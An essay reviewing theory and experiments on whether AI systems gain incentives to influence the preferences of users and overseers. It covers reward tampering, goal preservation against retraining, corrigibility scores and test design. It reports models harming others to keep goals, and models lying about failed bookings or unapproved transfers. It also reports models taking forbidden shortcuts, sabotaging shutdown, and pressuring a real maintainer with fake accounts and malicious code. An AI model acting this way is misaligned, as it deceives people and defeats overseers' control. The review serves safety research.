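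Kanwal and Tran's rule for changing desires and beliefs has much the same form. But here each $\theta$ also has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good according to one set of wishes and bad according to another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal under all the reward functions that the person could come to have. The tutor's problem is normatively ambiguous because only lessons are optimal under the student's original wishes and only the game is optimal under her new ones.

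In the paper's example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially values this at −100, but once the AI has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he values each further showing at 100. An AI that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each step by his preferences at the time, will convert him whenever it has more than two steps to act.

Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences a person if $\theta$ develops differently under the AI's policy than it would if the AI did nothing. They say an objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition of influence covers teaching as well as manipulation, and it also covers preventing a change that would otherwise have happened.

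They prove that an AI with a long enough horizon will have this incentive under fairly weak conditions. Their theorem covers deterministic problems in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then an AI that maximises satisfaction at each step will do better over a long enough horizon by causing the change. In the tutor example, the average is 1 after the change and 0.6 without it.

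Shortening the AI's planning horizon isn't a reliable remedy. It puts some kinds of influence out of the AI's reach and removes the incentive for others, but it also makes the AI ignore delayed drawbacks. For example, clickbait gets an immediate click but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it, even though one that plans further ahead would not.

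### Whose wishes should count?

An obvious fix is to judge everything by the student's original wishes. A round of the game is then worth only 0.1, so steering her earns 0.9 while ten lessons still earn 6.0, and the tutor no longer has a reason to steer her.

But suppose she would lose interest in Spanish on her own after the fifth step and ask for the game, and the tutor can only do what she asks. By her original wishes, five lessons and five rounds of the game are worth 3.5. If the tutor spends the first step making sure she never changes her mind, the nine lessons that follow are worth 5.4. A standard meant to protect her wishes therefore gives the tutor a reason to keep them from changing.

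Adding one more number, that a lesson is worth 0.2 by her new wishes, makes it possible to compare several standards:

| Wishes used to judge each step | Do what she asks | Steer her at once | Freeze her wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at that step | 8.0 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Those she has at the end | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Those she had at the start | 3.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Those she would have had at that step without the AI | 8.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

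Only the last standard favours doing what she asks, but it gives the tutor no credit for helping her form better wishes than she would have formed alone. If the most valuable thing a teacher could do for her is to keep her interested in Spanish past the fifth step, this standard penalises the tutor for doing so.

Carroll and colleagues call it "reward lock-in" when an AI keeps a person's wishes from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when designers record what he wants, an AI whose goal is to satisfy those wishes will steer him back to conspiracy theories whenever he starts to lose interest. Asking him again every few months may not help, because by then he will sincerely say that he wants more of them.

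An AI that judges by a person's original wishes can also push the person away from those wishes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI that serves this ambition will motivate him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still goes by his original wishes.

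They compare eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximise and find a fault in each:

| Notion | Wishes that count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those of each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Ignores how people came to have them |
| Initial reward | Those at the start | Can freeze them, or leave people unhappy |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have had without the AI | No improvement on the natural course, and influence is still possible |
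| Constrained real-time | Those of each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | May rule out nearly everything useful |
| Myopic | Present ones, one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | Those that designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which these are |
| ParetoUD | All those people could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

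Existing recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to optimising final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, by which time the answer may have flattered or misled them.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy must be at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have, and no other policy may be better by one of these functions without being worse by another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. In the tutor's case, the rule is too permissive, because it ensures only that the student is no worse off than she would be without the tutor. If doing nothing is worth 0, steering the student is worth 0.9 by her original wishes and 9.0 by her new ones, while lessons are worth 6.0 and 2.0. Both policies are better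 than doing nothing, and neither is better than the other by both sets of wishes, so ParetoUD allows both.

Carroll and colleagues assume that designers know every reward function a person could have and how each one arises. Real designers don't know this, but the assumption strengthens the result, because even designers who did would still have to decide which of a person's wishes count.

### Why this incentive isn't convergent

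The tutor's decision influences the student's wishes, which influence the tutor's reward, so by Everitt and colleagues' test the tutor could have an instrumental control incentive on her wishes. It does have one, because a tutor that maximises satisfaction at each step earns 9.0 by steering her. If it went on offering the game but her wishes developed as though it had never steered her, it would earn at most 0.9.

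The same test explains why judging by her original wishes didn't work. Her later wishes no longer affect the reward directly, but they still affect it through what she asks for and whether she then gets lessons or games. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. This breaks both chains, because a predicted click doesn't require anyone to click. They add that the predictive model must learn how people respond to each post in isolation, or its predictions will include the effects of earlier posts on their opinions. A comparable change for the tutor would be to reward it for offering lessons, whether or not she took them. The tutor would then have no reason to change her mind, but it might keep offering Spanish lessons after she had stopped listening.

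The incentives that Carroll and colleagues define are broader, because they include side effects. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a way to tell intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. They imagine someone who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. They prove that intention, as they define it, has the same test on a causal diagram as an instrumental control incentive.

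By this standard, the tutor intends to change the student's wishes, because it wouldn't steer her if she were going to switch to the game immediately anyway. Derek's AI doesn't intend to make him hate poetry. But Carroll and colleagues count both as influence, and both may matter to the person affected.

None of these incentives is convergent. Suppose a patient AI can leave the student with lessons and her original wishes for ever, or with the game and her new wishes for ever. Each choice leads to one lasting outcome, so exactly half of the goals without ties favour steering her. The tutor's incentive comes from the difference between 1 and 0.6 in its own reward, and most rearrangements of that reward wouldn't be goals of satisfying the student.

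A goal-specific incentive is easier to predict and to change than a convergent one. It leads the AI to steer people towards wishes that are easy to satisfy, whereas the adviser in the earlier example might have aimed for any of ten mental states, depending on its goal. Designers can also remove the incentive by changing the reward, as with the predicted clicks, although Carroll and colleagues' comparison shows how easily the new reward creates a different incentive.

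### Keeping a goal by way of the overseer

An overseer who can retrain an AI decides what goals it will have in future. If the AI cares about its future goals, it has a reason to control the overseer's preferences, even if its present goal concerns only the outside world. Omohundro and Bostrom both include keeping one's present goals among the things most agents would find useful. Whether a given AI cares about its future goals depends on which goal it uses to judge the future.

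Suppose an AI runs a warehouse for speed and earns 0.8 a day by that goal. Tonight its overseer will change its goal to safety. It will then earn 0.8 a day by the new goal, but only 0.3 by the old one. It can spend today, earning nothing, on persuading her either to leave the goal alone or to replace it with a trivial goal that pays 1 a day whatever happens. An AI with the trivial goal would do no work, and so earn nothing by the goal of speed. Over ten days the options are worth:

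| How the AI judges the ten days | Leave her alone | Persuade her to keep the goal | Persuade her to set the trivial goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day by the goal it has that day | 8.0 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Every day by its present goal, foreseeing the change | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Every day by its present goal, ignoring the change | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

An AI that judges outcomes by its future goals has an incentive to influence people's preferences so that its goal becomes easier to achieve. If it judges by its present goal and foresees that this goal will change, it has an incentive to prevent the change. If it plans as though its goal will stay the same whatever people come to prefer, it has no reason to spend time influencing their preferences.

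Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study the same three designs in a gridworld. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the reward function. On two other squares, the agent can change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that uses its current reward function to evaluate outcomes, and predicts the user's correction, avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function makes no detour to avoid the user or reach the other two squares, and ends up gathering diamonds.

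For agents that foresee the change, they prove that preserving the reward function can be the only instrumental goal concerning it, if three assumptions hold. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, must carry no information about how the world works, and must reward states of the world rather than reward functions themselves. An overseer can easily break the first assumption. If she trusts an AI more when she sees that its goal is safety, an AI whose goal is speed may accept safety as its new goal to gain her trust.

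Making an AI ignore changes to its goal is also a limited safeguard. An overseer who can retrain an AI can usually forbid it from doing things too, and those decisions affect the world directly. The warehouse AI in the last row of the table wouldn't try to stop its overseer from rewriting its goal, but if she banned forklifts, it might still try to change her mind. It also wouldn't protect its goal against accidents or intruders, and Everitt and colleagues mention this as a reason designers might prefer an agent that does.

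The power-seeking theorems apply to agents that foresee a change to their goals if we treat the retrained AI as part of the environment. Suppose there are ten lasting outcomes, and the overseer will give the AI a new goal that leads to the same one whatever its present goal is. If the AI can prevent this by influencing her, it can bring about any of the ten. For nine in ten goals that rank the outcomes without ties, including goals that concern only the outside world, the AI does better by influencing her, so the incentive is convergent. This example has much the same structure as TurnTrout's model in which a corrected AI has to finish at A.

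The count assumes that every AI judges the future by its present goal. If they all ignored the change in their goals, none would have this reason to influence her. If they judged by their future goals, all would want the trivial goal, provided it gave more reward than any other and they had long enough to collect it. The theorems can't establish which of these designs is likely, because swapping rewards doesn't change how an AI judges the future. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that this can depend on the learning algorithm. Agents trained with some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may foresee changes to their goals, while agents trained with Q-learning, which learns as though the agent will always take the best next action, may ignore them.

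### Learning processes that an AI can rig

Many AI systems are meant to learn their goal from people instead of having it written down in advance. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when an AI pursues its goal while still learning it. In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

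Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother, because that leads to the goal with the higher reward. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's policy changes the reward function that it can expect to learn:

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R\quad\text{depends on the policy }\pi .$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $P(R\mid h)$ is the probability that the agent ends up with reward function $R$ after that history.

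Rigging can make an agent do things that are bad by every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because a banker would get 10 − 1 = 9 and a doctor only 1, even though both a future banker and a future doctor would have been better off asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to a sure loss of this kind, and that an unriggable process never leads to one.

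In a gridworld version of the example, the mother's answer counted as the correct one. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the trained agent avoided asking either of them and remained undecided between the careers. It then went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9. Under the correct goal, this was worth −0.1, and the agent could have earned 0.9.

A process can be unriggable and still open to influence. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the agent's choice of whom to ask doesn't change the goal it can expect to learn. In the gridworld, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to earn 5.2, but he gave the wrong answer half the time, so its true average was 2.45. It would have averaged 5.0 by asking the mother.

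The stronger property is being "uninfluenceable", which means that the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Assistance games have this property because the human's goal is fixed from the start. Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, if an AI is told to maximise whatever reward function a person will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write its own instead. If it is told to maximise the reward function that the person would have written if the AI had never been switched on, tampering with the envelope doesn't change its goal.

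For an AI that learns from its overseer, the equivalent is to pursue what she would have wanted if it had never influenced her. This removes its reason to change her mind to get an easier goal. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the AI may still have an incentive to learn more about her wishes, and might interrogate her to do so. It may also ignore corrections. If she changes her mind because of something she learned from the AI, she wouldn't have done so without its influence, so the AI can disregard the change.

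Overseers may want to correct an AI after deployment, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers can avoid rigging by deciding in advance what counts as evidence about the goal, though they then have to get that decision right the first time.

### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that an agent must preserve its goals to be instrumentally rational, that is, to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent can take the means to a goal while it has that goal, and it no longer needs them once it has abandoned the goal. They conclude that the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

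In a comment on Southan's LessWrong post announcing *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall never gets painted. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get one.

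Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of the means to its goal, except when the means is the goal itself. By the time Marian leaves the wall unpainted, she has stopped wanting to paint it, so she never fails at anything she wants at the time. The critic answered that not taking the necessary means to a goal is itself irrational, whether or not a failure follows.

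Much of the disagreement comes from what it is to have a goal. Another commenter distinguished two ways for an agent to add up value over time:

$$\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

The first agent judges every future state by the values it has now, at $t_0$, so it has a reason to keep them. The second judges each state by the values it will have in that state, so it would switch to values that are easy to satisfy if it could. The warehouse AI that wants to keep its goal is the first kind of agent, and the one that wants the trivial goal is the second. Southan found it plausible that AIs would have preferences of the first kind, but said this would be a further assumption about them. He also agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said the paper doesn't predict what any agent will do.

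The objection therefore barely weakens the argument about overseers. The theorems count which policies are optimal for reward functions that stay the same, so every agent they describe is of the first kind. They don't depend on a claim about what rationality requires. Gallow, too, finds a bias towards keeping one's desires without assuming that an agent must keep them. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, an AI can either let its overseer change its goal or talk her out of it without making a mistake.

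A different objection applies to AIs with more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can help an agent achieve one of its final goals without helping it achieve the whole set. In the warehouse example, an AI that foresees the change gains 3.7 points by persuading the overseer to keep the goal rather than leaving her alone. If it also valued not interfering with her decision at more than 3.7 points, it would let her go ahead. The question is then whether designers can make such a value strong enough to outweigh the gain from interfering in every case.

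### Putting deference first

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes to do this with five separate scores, each weighted more heavily than the next. They reward waiting for a human decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. In the basic model, the assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to either approve the action or switch it off.

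The weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and any irreversible action loses at least half a point for caution. (The weights and the half point are illustrative.) The assistant scores +1 for waiting and −1 for anything else, so not waiting lowers its weighted score by 20. The most it could gain in return is 12 for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 2 for the task, a total of 19, so it waits whatever the task is. Nayebi proves that an optimal assistant with such weights always waits, leaves the switch working, says only true things, takes the most cautious action, and pursues its task within those limits.

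Nayebi's theorem doesn't contradict the power-seeking theorems, because the goals it covers aren't closed under permutation. Rearranging the task rewards leaves the assistant deferential. Swapping the scores for waiting and for acting immediately would produce an assistant that never waits, but the designers in Nayebi's model would not build such an assistant.

Trained systems only approximate their designers' scores, so Nayebi also limits how often errors can cause a failure. With the weights above, the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or acts incautiously is at most

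$$3.2\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far its policy falls short of the best one and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in its learned total score. If both are 0.01, the limit is 16%. Total scores range over tens of points, so that is a demanding level of accuracy for a fairly weak guarantee. A further theorem extends limits of this kind to assistants that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. But if an attacker can modify the assistant arbitrarily, Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether it will ever stop being corrigible.

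None of the five scores directly protects what an overseer wants, though they protect what she can do and, to some extent, what she believes. The switch score depends on whether the switch works when she uses it, not whether she is willing to use it. The truthfulness score requires only that every statement be true, so an assistant can get full marks by mentioning only its successes or by staying silent. The caution score could help if designers included the overseer's attitudes among the things the assistant must leave unchanged, but the theorem doesn't require them to.

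Her attitudes also affect whether the assistant does any good. Nayebi shows that an assistant can be fully corrigible and still do more harm than good. To prove that this assistant is beneficial on average, he assumes that the human switches it off whenever she expects that to turn out better than letting it act. An overseer who has grown attached to the assistant might leave it on even then, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

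## Do trained AI systems try to influence their overseers whatever their goal?

One AI manipulating its overseer doesn't show that most goals would have led it to do so. It might have an unusual goal or be copying behavior from its training text. To test the prediction, researchers would have to give AIs many different goals in a single environment, give them a chance to influence an overseer, and compare the results with a case where influence gains them nothing. The closest experiments each leave out part of this test.

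### What a test would look like

In a hypothetical experiment, ten copies of an AI run the same warehouse, each with a different outcome as its goal. Their overseer permits four of the ten outcomes. The AIs can write to her, but their instructions don't suggest trying to change her mind. If they act on the incentive described earlier for goals about the outside world, the six whose outcomes she forbids will try to influence her and the other four won't. In a second run, she permits all ten outcomes, so none of the AIs has anything to gain by influencing her. An AI that manipulates people out of habit would do so in both runs.

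Researchers would also need to record what kind of influence each AI attempted. An AI could pressure the overseer, for instance by threatening her, deceive her about what the outcome involves, or change her desires so that she favours the outcome. To distinguish the last kind from the other two, the researchers could lift the threat, correct any false beliefs and ask her again. If she went back to forbidding the outcome, the AI hadn't changed her desires.

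How the AIs get their goals also matters. If a model is given a goal in its prompt, its behavior may also depend on its other instructions and the habits it learned in training. Training a separate goal into each AI would be closer to what the theorems assume, but researchers would then have to check that each AI had learned the intended goal. Harris and Suo's gridworld agents learned policies for many goals in one environment, but they had no way to change what the human wanted or believed.

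### Fourteen goals and eighteen harms

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) paired 14 goals with 18 harms and asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, to choose in each of the 252 cases between doing the harm and losing the goal. Separately, they asked the model which goals would be worse to lose and which harms were more severe, and used its answers to compute a score for each goal and each harm.

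Together, the two scores explained 56% of the variation in choices that the researchers had held back from the analysis. Goal scores alone explained 23% and harm scores alone 30%. So the model was more likely to do harm when its goal was more important, but it didn't protect the goal regardless of the harm. In a version where the model gave its answer and then acted through a software tool, it almost always did the harm in 135 of the 252 cases and almost never did in 62.

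In every case, the model could keep its goal only by causing harm. The experiment therefore tested whether the model would act on an incentive, but not how many goals would create one. It had no comparison in which the model gained nothing by causing harm, and the harms weren't limited to ways of influencing an overseer.

Small changes in presentation had large effects. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the cases into a simulated mailbox. The model did the harm in 45% of runs when the prompt said this was the only way to keep the goal, and in 25% when the model had to work that out. When it also had to find the relevant messages, the figure fell to 3%. But in 84% of these runs the model neither did the harm nor refused, so the low figure is poor evidence of restraint.

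The mailbox resembles Anthropic's 2025 "agentic misalignment" experiments, in which a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced or to protect a goal given in its prompt, such as serving American interests. Anthropic compared runs with and without a threat of replacement or a conflict over the goal. This comparison can show whether the threat or the conflict matters, but showing that an incentive is convergent requires testing many goals. The choice of goal also affects how often a model does harm. Qwen ranked the goals that Jaipersaud and Creager took from earlier experiments of this kind near the middle of its scale, so the models would probably have done more harm if given a more important goal, and less if given a less important one.

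### Shortcuts that gain nothing

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) include a comparison with a useless option in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to exceed its budget, and the model could move credits from another team without the finance department's required approval. The researchers ran eight versions of each task three times per model, and the models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

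Six of the versions show what made the difference:

| Version of the task | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but the task is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 17.6% |

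When the shortcut was permitted, models used it far more often if it helped with the task, which is good evidence that usefulness matters, and not just a general tendency to try whatever is available. Blocking the approved procedure had the largest effect, while telling the model that success was critical had none. A review of the records confirmed 83 cases in which the model took the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of them, it had tried the approved procedure first.

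The shortcuts changed budgets, accounts and shutdown controls, and none worked by changing an overseer's mind. Each task also had its own goal and its own environment, so either could explain a difference between tasks. Of the 86 shortcuts, 73 came from three tasks, and 57 came from two Google Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. If the incentive was similar for all ten models, most of them usually didn't act on it.

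In one pair of runs with the budget task's approved procedure blocked, GLM-5.1 moved the credits and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A separate test on the Gemini models suggests that simple changes can make such shortcuts less common. With the procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They took it in four of 18 when the researchers reminded them of the policy, and in four of 18 when the researchers gave them an approved way to report the problem.

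### Learning to please users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that training can teach a model to influence people. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip might not be a good idea. In another, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks when users who went ahead gave better ratings.

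Some simulated users didn't reward manipulation, so comparing them with those who did comes close to the test needed. In conversations about users' personal problems, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour by users who would reward this, while still giving the others appropriate advice. It learned to distinguish the two groups even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation. One would expect this if training had taught the model to influence people only when doing so was rewarded.

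The experiment didn't test a variety of goals. All the models learned from users' approval, so the incentive was goal-specific, like that of the tutor who steers a student towards an easy game. An AI that didn't need anyone's approval might not have learned to influence users. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the users were themselves language models. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and others that found a related effect with real people, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

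Attempts to prevent the behaviour sometimes changed its form. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking. This is harder to detect. Other models, including a larger one from Google's Gemma 2 family, also learned harmful behaviour from this kind of training.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

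In July 2026, an AI model tried to influence a real person who stood in the way of its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model, which had access to the real internet, submitted malicious code to a software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

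The maintainer couldn't retrain or shut down the model, so they weren't an overseer. But they could reject the code, much as an overseer can refuse permission.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, the model still continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. When asked directly in the same situation, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person.

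They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried. A model could deliver the code without first trying to sway a human reviewer, so these rates measure attempted attacks rather than influence over people. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models.

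In every scenario, the assigned goal was to solve a hacking exercise, and none tested a case where attacking an outsider wouldn't have helped. Some indirect evidence suggests that the prospect of success mattered. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. The other five models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. A low attack rate may therefore mean that a model lacked a workable method, and easier conditions could raise the rate.

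### Which kinds of influence the evidence covers

Researchers have observed pressure and deception, but not lasting changes in what anyone wants:

| Experiment | Pressing someone to decide differently | Deceiving someone | Changing what someone wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, by nudging users towards or away from an action | Yes, about failed bookings | Not measured |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | No | False claims in some final reports | No |
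| The July 2026 incident | Yes, through fake accounts | Yes, about who was asking | Not measured |

One of the false claims in the office tasks was that finance had approved an unauthorised transfer. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such claims don't prove that a model meant to deceive anyone.

The fake accounts combined pressure with deception. They could have convinced the maintainer that several people wanted the change, which would have made refusing it less comfortable. But they wouldn't have changed the maintainer's idea of what the project should be, and a maintainer who learned that one AI had written all the messages would have no reason left to give in.

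Williams and colleagues came closest to studying desires. A user who is talked out of a trip might stop wanting to travel, or might still want to go but expect bad weather. To tell which, the researchers would have had to correct the user's beliefs about the weather and ask again. They measured ratings and actions instead, and a simulated user has no desires that last beyond the conversation. So none of these experiments tests the adviser example, in which nine in ten goals gave the AI a reason to control what its overseer wants.

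### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Models could talk about resisting oversight simply because the text they learned from contains such talk. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined how such talk changes during training by giving InstrumentalEval to 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 tasks from 2025 that covers evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and pretending to be aligned.

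After learning to imitate example answers, the model showed such behaviour in 25% of tasks. The figure rose to 38% after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and to 46% early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. By the end of training, the figure had fallen to 12%. So imitation can produce a fair amount of this behaviour before any reinforcement learning, and more reinforcement learning doesn't always increase it.

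The fall is only weak evidence against a convergent incentive, though. This kind of training rewards a correct answer to a mathematics problem whatever the model has said about shutdown, so it gives the model little incentive to influence anyone. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, which did reward influence, models learned it within a few rounds of training. InstrumentalEval also changes the situation along with the goal, and it scores what a model writes, whether or not the model could act on it. Two AI judges agreed on only 69% of the scores on average, and on 55% at the peak.

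A model might also treat a dramatic scenario as a story and play the villain. In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, however, adding a fictional setting made Qwen less willing to choose harm. A model can behave better when it suspects a test. Later Claude models attacked outsiders less often than Mythos 5, but they more often recognised that researchers were testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement this explained. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks may be weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world.

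Some models have also had good reason to be confused. In separate incidents, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Mythos 5 also often said that the maintainer wasn't real, but its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found all supported the conclusion that let the model continue, which they call motivated reasoning. Williams and colleagues used the same term for models that justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. In both cases, the models' stated reasons are weak evidence of why they acted as they did.

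Unclear instructions can lead to behavior that looks like a drive for self-preservation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe experiments in which models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during simple mathematics tasks. A later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguity about whether the model should finish the task or allow the shutdown. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' own experiment, vague rules more than tripled the use of shortcuts, but blocking a procedure increased it much more, even though the rules were clear.

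To separate a desire for approval from a convergent incentive, researchers could have an AI work with two people, one who only rates its work and one who only decides what it may do. An AI that has learned to seek approval would flatter the first person, while one that wants to keep its options open would try to influence the second. Mythos 5 pressured someone who could block its plan but didn't rate its work, so it probably wasn't seeking that person's approval.

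Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to complete its assigned task, though they call their evidence for this indirect. That motive is hard to distinguish from a convergent incentive, because an AI with a strong habit of finishing tasks will influence people whenever this helps, whatever the task is. It would behave as if it had many different goals when it had only one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues similarly concede that evidence of a model acting instrumentally within a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals.

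Once a task is over, an AI that only wanted to finish it should have no further use for an overseer's trust, while one with a lasting goal of its own might keep cultivating that trust. Few of these experiments could show this difference, because they rarely gave a model a chance to prepare for later work. In one of the seven office tasks, the shortcut was to leave hidden notes for future sessions, but that task and three others together accounted for only 13 of the 86 shortcuts.
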